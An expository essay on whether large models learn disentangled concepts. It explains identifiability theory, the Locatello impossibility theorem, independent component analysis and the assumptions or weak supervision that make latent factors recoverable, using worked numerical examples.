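# Identifiability theory and the claim that large models learn disentangled concepts

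## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a picture, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Researchers call such a list a disentangled representation when each property a person would name in the input, such as a sentence's tense or an object's colour, has its own place in the list. Identifiability theory, which developed in statistics and machine learning, is the study of when we can know that a learned representation matches the true variables behind the data. Both subjects bear on the claim that as models grow, their internal representations separate concepts more cleanly.

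Guide Labs (2026) made the claim in almost those words in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws*, about language models that the company had trained to keep labelled concepts apart. The claim is contrary to the usual expectation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), for example, warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they work may widen with scale. However, *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) and *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) are among the papers that suggest a similar trend in ordinary models.

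Whether the claim is true matters because most ways of inspecting or adjusting a model's internals assume that one concept can be read or changed separately from the others. A detector trained to read truth from a model's internal numbers may instead detect something that merely accompanies truth in the training examples, a concern of Marks and Tegmark that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up. Monitoring has the same weakness. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) built detectors for harmful requests that also flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Steering a model towards one behaviour may also change others, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists among the possible reasons why steering fails.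 Similarly, someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology may want to keep its knowledge of chemistry. For this reason, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained models with different degrees of separation between biology and everything else.

### From a sentence to a vector

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a stored vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, using the tokens that came before it. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2025) gives the example of "bank", which has the same stored vector beside "loan" as beside "river" but has a different vector in each context after the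 later layers.

The representation is the vector at a stated layer. Its entries are called activations, and their number is the width, m. The models that Wybitul and colleagues trained have 16 layers and a width of 1,024, while the larger models that Tsatsos studied have widths from 3,584 to 5,120. The encoder is the part of the network that maps the input x to the representation r(x). In a language model, it consists of all the layers up to the chosen one. A twelve-token sentence has twelve vectors at each layer, so we must choose how to get a single vector for the whole sentence. Tsatsos averages the vectors of the last eight tokens.

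A concept is any property of an input that a person could name. A factor of variation, or factor, is one of the variables that generated the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the usual assumption that values for the factors are sampled first and an observation is then generated from them. Tense, for example, is a concept, but it counts as a factor only if we assume that the writer chose a tense and then wrote the sentence to fit it.

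Two tools connect concepts to vectors. The first, a linear probe, predicts a concept from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results and an offset. The sign of the total gives the prediction, so a positive total might mean present tense and a negative total past tense. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), the paper by Alain and Bengio that introduced the method, uses probes to measure how well a flat boundary separates the classes at each layer. The probe does not change the model. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it.

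Steering, in its simplest form, adds a concept to a model's activations by replacing the vector h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the direction that represents the concept and α sets the strength of the addition. The remaining layers then run as usual. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) make an addition of this kind at every token of the prompt and of the model's answer.

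### Tense and sentiment in two dimensions

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for four concepts. Two of these, tense and sentiment, make an example small enough to work by hand. Let t be +1 for the present tense and −1 for the past, and let s be +1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one. Four sentences cover the possibilities: "The food is wonderful" (t = 1, s = 1), "The food is awful" (1, −1), "The food was wonderful" (−1, 1) and "The food was awful" (−1, −1). A model of width 2 could represent each sentence by the pair (t, s), so that the first coordinate holds only tense and the second only sentiment. If the four sentences are equally common, knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other.

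Rotating the representation by 45 degrees turns it into ((t − s)/√2, (t + s)/√2). "The food is awful" lands at (1.41, 0), "The food was wonderful" lands at (−1.41, 0), and the other two sentences have a first coordinate of zero. The first coordinate now responds to a blend of present tense and displeasure. This is coordinate mixing, in which single coordinates of the representation depend on several factors. Yet going from past to present still moves the vector along one fixed direction, (0.71, 0.71), and going from negative to positive moves it along another, (−0.71, 0.71), at right angles to the first. A probe with weights 0.71 and 0.71 recovers t perfectly. The rotation loses no information, and a later layer can use the rotated code as easily as the original. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot single out the true factors, and this freedom to rotate the representation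 is one source of their impossibility theorem.

In much of the older literature, entanglement means coordinate mixing, although the definition has never been settled. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) describes two readings. One requires each coordinate to depend on a single factor, and the other requires each factor to appear in a single coordinate. Ridgeway and Mozer, in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018), call these properties modularity and compactness. A model of width 3 that stored (t, t, s) would be modular but not compact, since tense takes up two coordinates. It seems harsh to call that code entangled, and *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) allows a factor to have its own subspace of several dimensions. Here, coordinate mixing means only a failure of modularity.

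Directional overlap occurs if, for example, tense stays along (1, 0) but sentiment points along (0.6, 0.8), so that the representation is (t + 0.6s, 0.8s). The angle between the two directions is now about 53 degrees, and its cosine is 0.6, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means identical directions. Measuring tense by how far a vector extends along the tense direction gives t + 0.6s, which depends on sentiment as well as tense. The result is 1.6 for "The food is wonderful" but only 0.4 for "The food is awful".

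Different probe weights can remove the leak, though. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) computes t + 0.6s − 0.6s, which is exactly t, and weights (0, 1.25) recover s. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call the vector that a feature adds to the activations its representation vector, and the vector used to read the feature back its probe vector. To read a feature without interference, its probe vector must be at right angles to the representation vectors of the other features, but the representation vectors need not be at right angles to one another. Two concepts in two dimensions always have such probes if their directions do not coincide, but no full set of such probes exists when there are more concepts than dimensions.

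Statistical dependence can arise without any change to the code. Suppose we keep the clean pair (t, s), but of 100 sentences from restaurant reviews, 40 are in the present tense and positive, 40 are in the past tense and negative, and 10 fall into each of the other two groups. The coordinates are still pure and the directions still perpendicular, but someone who knows only the tense coordinate can now guess the sentiment correctly 80% of the time instead of 50%. Each coordinate carries 0.28 bits of information about the other, out of a possible 1. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the more familiar example that tall people tend to have long feet, although we can imagine changing one without the other. A representation that encodes both accurately will also carry the correlation. The dependence already in the data is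 therefore a fairer target for the dependence between coordinates than zero.

Correlated data can also make concepts appear to overlap when they don't in the code. A common way to find a concept's direction is to subtract the average vector of the sentences without the concept from the average of those with it. In the lopsided reviews, this gives (2, 1.2) for tense and (1.2, 2) for sentiment. Their cosine is 0.88, even though the model stores the two concepts at right angles. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) calls concept directions entangled when their cosines are high. Its examples are facial attributes that often occur together in the photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones. The high cosines between their directions might come from the model, the photographs or both.

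The remaining sense concerns the effects of changing a coordinate. With the clean code and balanced data, the later layers might choose a tense for the next words from the first coordinate, but set how favourable those words are by adding half of the first coordinate to the second. (A model might learn this from reviews like the ones above.) Steering from past to present adds 2 to the first coordinate, so the output's tense moves by 2, as intended, but its sentiment also rises by 1. This is an off-target effect. It arises in the later layers, so no inspection of the representation at the steered layer would reveal it.

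The effect also runs in only one direction, since adding 2 to the second coordinate makes the output more favourable without changing its tense. A cosine cannot express this asymmetry. As Ong and colleagues point out, cosine similarity is symmetric by definition, whereas steering A may affect B differently from how steering B affects A, even in sign. *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses "entanglement" for side effects of this kind, so two papers can both report on entanglement without measuring any of the same quantities.

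| Version of the example | Coordinates that depend on both factors | Cosine between the directions | Information shared by the two readings | Shift in output sentiment when tense is steered from past to present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean code, balanced data | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Slanted sentiment direction | 1 of 2 | 0.6 | 0 bits | 0 |
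| Clean code, correlated data | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Clean code, later layers blend | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 bits | 1 |

The rotated and slanted rows assume that probes and later layers use the correct weights for the code. Directional overlap always involves some coordinate mixing, because directions that overlap must share at least one coordinate. The rotated code shows that coordinates can also mix when directions don't overlap.

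### What grows when a model grows

"Scale" is almost as ambiguous. It can mean the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts; the amount of training data, counted in tokens; or the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations. A common approximation relating the three is C ≈ 6PD, where C is compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. By this formula, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens and one with 2 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens both require about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. If their concepts are separated to different degrees, compute cannot explain the difference.

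Comparisons between published models often change parameters, data and compute all at once. Pythia, a family of open language models, makes it possible to hold data or model size fixed. Its models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data, according to *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025). *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports that the eight sizes in the main suite were also trained on the data in the same order. Comparing the finished models therefore varies parameters, and compute with them, while data stays fixed. Pythia's developers also released copies saved during training, so one can hold size fixed and vary the amount of data, although a copy saved halfway through only approximates a model whose whole training was planned around half the data.

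Width usually grows with parameter count, from 128 to 5,120 across Pythia, but models with different parameter counts can have the same width. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, two of the models that Tsatsos used, both have a width of 5,120. The models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) go from 998 million to 8.5 billion parameters at a constant width of 1,664, because the larger one is a mixture of experts, which runs only some of its parameters on each token.

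Two directions picked at random in an m-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about ±1/√m. Its magnitude is about 0.09 at a width of 128, the smallest Pythia model's, and 0.014 at 5,120, the largest's. Average overlap would therefore fall more than sixfold from the smallest model to the largest even if the directions represented no concepts. A drop in overlap supports the claim only if it exceeds the drop for random directions. Each of the other quantities also needs a null baseline, the score it would give where there is no concept to find.

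To test the claim, we need to specify which of the four quantities falls, with which kind of scale, in which models, and compared with what baseline. The choice of models matters because training that rewards a model for keeping labelled concepts apart might produce a trend that ordinary training, which only rewards next-token prediction, does not.

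## Why data alone cannot single out the true factors

Language models are ordinarily trained on text without labels for concepts such as tense or sentiment. If a model separates these concepts anyway, something else must favour the separation, and the data is the obvious candidate. Statisticians faced this problem decades ago in factor analysis, which tries to explain many measurements by a few hidden variables. They found that very different sets of hidden variables can fit the same data equally well.

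### What it would mean to recover the factors

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a statistical model identifiable if no two settings of its parameters give the same distribution of observations. One of their examples is a computer program that imitates a coin. It draws a number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a program with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 has the same chance of heads as one with mean 3 and standard deviation 6. We cannot determine which program is running from the tosses, however many we observe.

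Hidden factors raise the same difficulty. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the factors, and let the generator g be the function that turns them into an observation, x = g(z). A learned model has a generator of its own, and its encoder r runs that generator backwards, from the observation to the model's version of the factors. Following the true factors into the data and out again through the encoder gives r(g(z)). Perfect recovery would make this equal to z, but some differences are harmless, such as the order in which the factors come out. The definition therefore includes a class H of maps that we are willing to tolerate. The factors are identifiable up to H if every model that reproduces the distribution of x satisfies

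r(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in H.

The strictest of the three usual classes of ambiguity allows only permutation and rescaling, so (z₁, z₂) might come back as (−2z₂, 0.5z₁). The affine class allows h(z) = Mz + b, where M is any invertible matrix and b is a fixed offset. The third class allows permutation and an invertible nonlinear function of each factor, so (z₁, z₂) might come back as (z₂³, z₁). Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that we can't avoid this last ambiguity by knowing only that the factors are independent, because if z₁ and z₂ are independent, so are any functions of each one separately.

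Recovery up to either of the first two classes rules out coordinate mixing, because each coordinate depends on a single factor. Affine recovery is much weaker and allows both coordinate mixing and directional overlap, since the affine class includes the rotated and slanted versions of the tense and sentiment code. It would still guarantee that a linear probe with the right weights could read every factor.

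A method can also recover the same factors every time without recovering the true ones. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call agreement between separate training runs "statistical identifiability" and agreement with the variables behind the data "structural identifiability". They note that models trained in different ways seem to be converging on similar representations. This is evidence of statistical identifiability, but all of those models could still share the same entangled code.

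### Rotating Gaussian factors

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent factors from mixtures of them. In the standard example, several microphones at a party each record a different blend of the same voices. In linear ICA, each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, so x = Az, where x is the vector of recordings, z is the vector of voices, and A is an unknown matrix.

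Linear ICA fails if the factors are Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1 have the joint density

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The points (3, 4) and (5, 0) both lie at distance 5, for example, so they are equally likely. Rotation preserves distances, and the rotated factors are therefore again independent Gaussians with the same density. For any rotation U, we can rewrite Az as (AUᵀ)(Uz), which explains the recordings just as well with different voices. Hyvärinen and colleagues also give a counting argument. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, and n recordings have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to fix the n² entries of A.

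Other distributions don't have this symmetry. If z₁ and z₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, their possible values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes a diamond, where the second coordinate must be zero when the first is at its maximum, so the new coordinates are not independent. The coordinates of the rotated code for tense and sentiment are also dependent, since the second is zero whenever the first is 1.41 or −1.41. Pierre Comon proved a general theorem, which *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates. If at most one of the independent factors is Gaussian, any linear unmixing that gives independent components has found the true factors, up to order and scale. Comon's proof uses the fact that two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both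 is Gaussian.

### Independent components from any data

A picture is not a weighted sum of the position, colour and lighting of the objects in it, and a sentence is even less like one. Comon's guarantee does not hold when the generator can be nonlinear. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions when the mixing function is unrestricted. Their proof generalises a 1952 construction by Georges Darmois. They published a journal article on the result in 1999.

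Take any two observed variables x₁ and x₂ and compute

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The first number, y₁, is the rank of x₁ among all observations, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The second, y₂, is the rank of x₂ among observations with the same x₁. These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is true of y₂ whatever the value of x₁, so y₂ is independent of y₁. With more variables, we rank each new one among the observations that have the same values for all the earlier ones.

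The construction can fail to recover the true factors, as an example with two lamps shows. Their brightnesses are independent, and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Meter A reads the sum of the brightnesses, and meter B reads only the second lamp. Suppose the lamps are at 0.2 and 0.6, so the meters read 0.8 and 0.6. If we start from meter B, the construction gives y₁ = 0.6 and y₂ = 0.2, which are the true brightnesses. If we start from meter A, then for sums up to 1 the formulas are y₁ = (sum)²/2 and y₂ = (second lamp)/(sum), which give 0.32 and 0.75. Turning up only the first lamp, from 0.2 to 0.4, then changes both components, to 0.5 and 0.6.

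Both answers consist of two independent components with uniform distributions, so we can't use independence to choose between them. Linear ICA would have found the lamps, since the meters add brightnesses and the brightnesses are not Gaussian, but only because it excludes ratios as possible components.

We could also start with any smooth function of the two readings instead of one meter's reading, provided that the readings can still be recovered from the new variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that any such function can then be taken for an independent component. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that each raw observed variable would therefore count as one. Requiring non-Gaussian components doesn't help, because we can stretch each component separately to give it any distribution we like.

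### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

The Darmois construction shows that unmixing can go wrong. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) went further and proved that every set of true factors has alternatives that are completely entangled with it. Let z have two or more independent factors with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point).

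The proof brings the rotation of Gaussians back for factors that are not Gaussian. It has four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its rank, F(z), which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each uniform value into a Gaussian one with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function Φ.
3. Multiply by a rotation or reflection matrix A that has no zero entries. The result is still a set of independent Gaussians.
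4. Undo the first two steps, so that each new factor has the distribution of the old one in its place.

The full map is f = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ A ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F, applied from right to left. Every step except A acts on each factor separately, so by the chain rule ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is Aᵢⱼ multiplied by a positive number, and is nonzero whenever Aᵢⱼ is. Locatello and colleagues use A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. For two factors and v = (√0.1, √0.9), the rows of A are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8), and other choices of v give infinitely many more suitable matrices.

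As a numerical example, imagine a program that draws grey discs. It picks a radius between 10 and 20 pixels and a brightness between 0 and 100, independently and with all values equally likely. The table applies the proof to three discs, using a 45-degree rotation as A. Disc B differs from disc A only in radius, and disc C only in brightness.

| Step | Disc A | Disc B | Disc C |
|---|---|---|---|
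| True radius and brightness | 18.4, 50 | 11.6, 50 | 18.4, 84 |
| Ranks | 0.84, 0.50 | 0.16, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Gaussian values | 0.99, 0 | −0.99, 0 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| After rotation | 0.70, 0.70 | −0.70, −0.70 | 0, 1.41 |
| Ranks again | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.50, 0.92 |
| New factors | 17.6, 76 | 12.4, 24 | 15.0, 92 |

Changing either the radius or the brightness alone changes both new factors. Yet the new factors are independent and spread evenly over the same ranges as the old ones. A second program could pick the new factors, convert them to a radius and brightness with f⁻¹, and draw the disc as before. The two programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so the pictures contain no evidence about which program made them. An encoder that outputs radius and brightness is disentangled if the first program made the pictures and entangled if the second one did.

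Because radius and brightness are uniform, f combines a rotation with a nonlinear distortion, so it is not affine and no linear probe on the new factors recovers the radius exactly. If both factors were Gaussian, f would be only a rotation, which a linear probe could undo.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether six methods of the time disentangled factors in practice. All six were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. Training pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates, which, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, recreates the old rotation problem. Each method added a different penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The team trained 12,600 models, running each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds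 (the starting points for the random choices in training), on seven datasets of simple images with known factors. All the models had the same architecture and produced vectors with ten coordinates, and the team scored them with six measures of disentanglement.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

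Random variation between runs matters because the team found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. Quantities computed from images alone, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. The team also took the method and penalty strength that had scored best in one setting and used them in another. On the same dataset and measure, but with a new seed, this choice did at least as well as a random model 80.7% of the time. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when both the dataset and the measure changed.

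A VAE's encoder outputs a mean vector and a spread for each image, and training uses a random sample around that mean. In the experiments, stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of the samples less statistically dependent, as intended. But researchers usually take the mean vector as the representation, and the dependence between its coordinates generally rose with the strength of the penalty. Only one method, which directly penalises correlations in the mean vector, kept this dependence consistently low.

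Disentanglement also did not clearly help with later learning. The team trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation and divided their accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. I would not put much weight on this result, and neither do Locatello and colleagues, because few of the models were well disentangled. A follow-up paper, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), cites later work that found disentanglement useful for fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

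In the journal version, Locatello and colleagues extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same main conclusions. They did not test the effect of scale in either version, because they held model size fixed. Among models that fit the data well, the degree of disentanglement depended largely on chance, as we would expect from the theorem.

### Does the theorem apply to large models?

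The theorem doesn't imply that a large language model must be trained with labels to have disentangled concepts, although some of the ways around the theorem are less promising than they look.

The two disc programs produce exactly the same distribution of pictures, so even infinite data would not distinguish them, as Locatello and colleagues stress in their commentary. A bigger network does not help by fitting the data better, because both programs already fit perfectly. If anything, a more flexible network can express more of the contorted generators that the theorem relies on. So if larger models do separate concepts better, a closer fit to the data can't be the whole explanation. Something must also favour the separated solution over alternatives that fit equally well, and its effect must grow with model size.

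The theorem assumes independent factors. The concepts in real text are dependent, but this doesn't make them identifiable. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold for dependent factors, and Gresele and colleagues give a reason: the Darmois construction produces independent components even from dependent factors. So when data points are drawn independently from one distribution, no assumption about the distribution of the factors is enough by itself to identify them.

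A less familiar condition is that the factors must have a density, which excludes yes-or-no concepts such as tense in the four-sentence example. The ambiguity still remains when all four sentences are equally common. We can keep tense, t, and replace sentiment, s, with the product ts, which is +1 for "The food is wonderful" and "The food was awful" and −1 for the other two. These two factors are also independent, but ts mixes tense with sentiment. If instead 70% of sentences are in the present tense and 60% are positive, independently, the four sentences have frequencies of 42%, 28%, 18% and 12%. Tense and sentiment are the only two binary factors that are independent under those frequencies, so the data single out the true factors, up to order and sign. I doubt that this helps much with real text, in which tense and sentiment are correlated and accompany thousands of other properties.

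Text also comes in sequences, while the Darmois argument treats observations as separate draws. Hyvärinen and colleagues review several proofs that factors with enough structure over time are identifiable, all of which assume that the same generator acts at every moment. If we treat a whole document as a single observation and allow any generator, the factors are again unidentifiable.

Labels get around the theorem, and a small number may be enough. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) reports that labels for between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data were enough to train and select disentangled models on the seven image datasets. Guide Labs trained its models with labelled concepts, so the theorem is no objection to its result. The theorem might still apply to ordinary models, which are trained without such labels.

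For those, the best reply is that natural data and real networks are not arbitrary. The second disc program must contain the exact distribution of radii and brightnesses to work, because f uses F at both ends. If the discs became mostly small, the same f would no longer give independent factors. Gresele and colleagues argue that natural mechanisms are seldom fine-tuned to their inputs in this way, just as guests at a party don't choose where to stand based on where the microphones are. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, go further and prove that factors are identifiable without labels or independence if, among other conditions, each factor changes the observation in a direction at right angles to the effects of the others. They present this as a challenge to the impossibility claims. It seems to me an example of what Locatello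 and colleagues asked for, an explicit assumption about the data that rules out the rivals. No theorem about generators can establish whether the concepts in text satisfy that assumption.

Locatello and colleagues say that their theorem does not make disentanglement impossible in practice, because a network may naturally settle on the separated solution. On synthetic image benchmarks, Nelson and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA did about as well as some of the best specialised methods, without any labels. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) is closer to the case of large general-purpose models. It studies networks trained on the structures of molecules and materials, and measures how well a linear probe can read a structure's geometry after removing everything that can be linearly predicted from its chemical composition. It attributes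 the differences between models to the training task, the symmetries built into the architecture and the diversity of the training data, and finds that the task mattered more than the architecture.

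## What assumptions or supervision make the factors recoverable

The second disc program can imitate the first only because we allow it any generator and observe only single pictures from one fixed distribution. Every known method for recovering the factors changes one of these conditions.

Linear ICA assumes that the generator computes only weighted sums of the factors. This rules out the nonlinear conversions in f, the map from the true factors to the alternative ones, and leaves only its rotation. Rotating non-Gaussian factors would make them dependent, so the true factors are identifiable up to order and scale. However, the assumption is too restrictive for images and text.

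### A variable that shifts the factors

The map f also depends on how often each radius and brightness occurs. Suppose several machines draw the discs and we know which machine drew each one. One machine draws mostly small discs and another mostly dark ones, but they all turn a radius and a brightness into a picture in the same way. A single f must then give independent factors for every machine.

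Suppose two independent Gaussian factors both have variance 1 on one machine. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives coordinates that are also independent. If the first factor has variance 4 on another machine and the second still has variance 1, the same rotation gives coordinates with a correlation of 0.6. Only the original factors are independent on both machines, so the change in variance rules out the rotation.

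Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved a general version of this result. Their auxiliary variable u could be the time, a class label or the text that accompanies an image. The factors must be independent given u but may be correlated overall. For example, the lopsided restaurant reviews could come from two websites. On one, about 89% of sentences would be in the present tense and about 89% would be positive, and on the other both figures would be about 11%. Tense and sentiment would be independent within each website.

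The distributions of the factors must also vary enough with u. With n factors, the theorem requires 2n + 1 values of u at which the slopes and curvatures of the factors' log-densities differ in linearly independent ways. Each factor can then be recovered up to order and an invertible function. To find the factors, the method trains a network to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs with a randomly chosen u.

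Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built the idea into an identifiable VAE, or iVAE. Given u, its factors are independent, with densities of the form

p(zᵢ | u) = Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u) · exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)).

Each factor has k fixed functions T, and u changes their weights λ. Q is also fixed, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance σ² both depend on u has k = 2, with T = (z, z²) and λ = (μ/σ², −1/(2σ²)). With n factors, the variability condition requires nk + 1 values of u such that subtracting the first weight vector from each of the others gives linearly independent vectors. Two such Gaussian factors would therefore need five values of u. These conditions determine the values of T up to an invertible linear map. If k is at least 2 and the generator is smooth enough, they also determine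 the factors up to their order and an invertible function of each one.

An important exception occurs when the factors are Gaussian and u changes only their means. The rotated factors are then still independent Gaussians for every u, with rotated means. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that in this case the recovered factors can still be a linear mixture of the true ones.

In simulations with five factors and 40 values of u, the iVAE's factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. *I Don't Need u* (2021) points out that the guarantee also assumes unlimited data, an infinitely flexible model and training that reaches the global optimum. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) adds that the iVAE cannot represent dependencies that remain between the factors once we know u.

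### Pairs that share a factor

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) replaces single pictures with pairs that share some factors, such as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm. Nobody has to label which factors the two pictures share.

Suppose the program makes each pair of grey discs by keeping either the radius or the brightness the same and drawing a new value for the other. Disc A can then form a pair with disc B, which has the same brightness, or with disc C, which has the same radius. As we have seen, both rival factors change in both pairs, so a program that kept one rival factor fixed in each pair could not have produced them.

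The same is true of any other blend. Suppose the candidate factors w₁ and w₂ depend smoothly on radius r and brightness b, and that we can smoothly recover r and b from them.

1. In every pair with the same radius, either w₁ or w₂ must stay the same. By comparing discs with closer and closer brightnesses, we find that ∂w₁/∂b or ∂w₂/∂b is zero at every point.
2. Both can't be zero at the same point, because a small change in brightness would then have no first-order effect on either candidate, and the inverse would not be smooth.
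3. The zero can't switch from one derivative to the other as r and b vary. The derivatives are continuous, so both would be zero where the switch happened. One candidate, say w₁, therefore doesn't depend on brightness anywhere, and w₁ = h₁(r).
4. By the same reasoning, pairs with the same brightness imply that one candidate doesn't depend on radius anywhere. It can't be w₁, which would then be constant, so w₂ = h₂(b).

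The pairs therefore identify radius and brightness up to order and an invertible function of each. They rule out the rotation used in the impossibility proof, because a rotation with no zero entries would change every coordinate when only one factor changes. This two-factor argument doesn't use independence, although the general theorem assumes it.

The general theorem also assumes that we know how many factors change in each pair, and that for every factor there are two possible sets of shared factors with only that factor in common. If discs also had a position, and the two discs in every pair shared only their position, we could still rotate radius and brightness together without contradicting any pair.

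The method estimates which factors a pair shares by comparing the two encodings coordinate by coordinate and treating a coordinate as shared if its difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences. Locatello, Poole and colleagues trained more than 15,000 models on five image datasets and found that pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably. The reconstruction error on pairs also helped them pick good models without labels, which had not worked with single images. They acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had already analysed stronger forms of supervision, including pairs with a known shared factor and pairs ranked by a factor.

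### Actions with few effects

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that most causes have few direct effects. In its example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball while someone steers the robot. Steering directly affects the robot but not the tree or the ball. The method draws an arrow from each action and each earlier factor to every factor it directly affects. It then favours the factors that explain the data with the fewest arrows.

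A preference for fewer arrows from actions to factors can make Gaussian factors with changing means recoverable. Suppose one action adds 2 to the first factor and another adds 2 to the second, which gives two arrows. After a 45-degree rotation, each action raises or lowers both coordinates by 1.41, which gives four. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so only the preference for fewer arrows rules out the rotation.

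The theorem requires that we can single out every factor by intersecting the sets of factors that different actions affect, and that the effects vary enough. The first condition can hold even when every action affects several factors. For example, if one action affects factors 1 and 2, another affects 1 and 3, and a third affects 2 and 3, then each pair of actions has a different single factor in common. For Gaussian factors with fixed variance, the theorem guarantees recovery up to order, scale and a constant offset.

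On simulated data with ten factors, most competing methods recovered a linear mixture of the factors but did not separate them. Penalising arrows separated them much better. The penalty also helped, though less, on all but one of the datasets that violated an assumption.

### Limits on the generator

Some assumptions about the generator require no extra observations. A generator is a local isometry if equally small changes in the factors, in any direction, always change the observation by the same amount. If the true generator and an alternative are both local isometries, the map between their factors must preserve distances, so it can only rotate, reflect or shift them. Linear ICA can then undo the rotation if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian. Horan and colleagues proposed this combination in 2021, as Nelson and colleagues explain.

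Nelson and colleagues give the example of a white square that slides across a black background. A small move flips the same number of pixels wherever the square starts, so a generator that varies only the square's position is an isometry. If the square's size also varies, the generator is no longer exactly an isometry, because moving a larger square flips more pixels.

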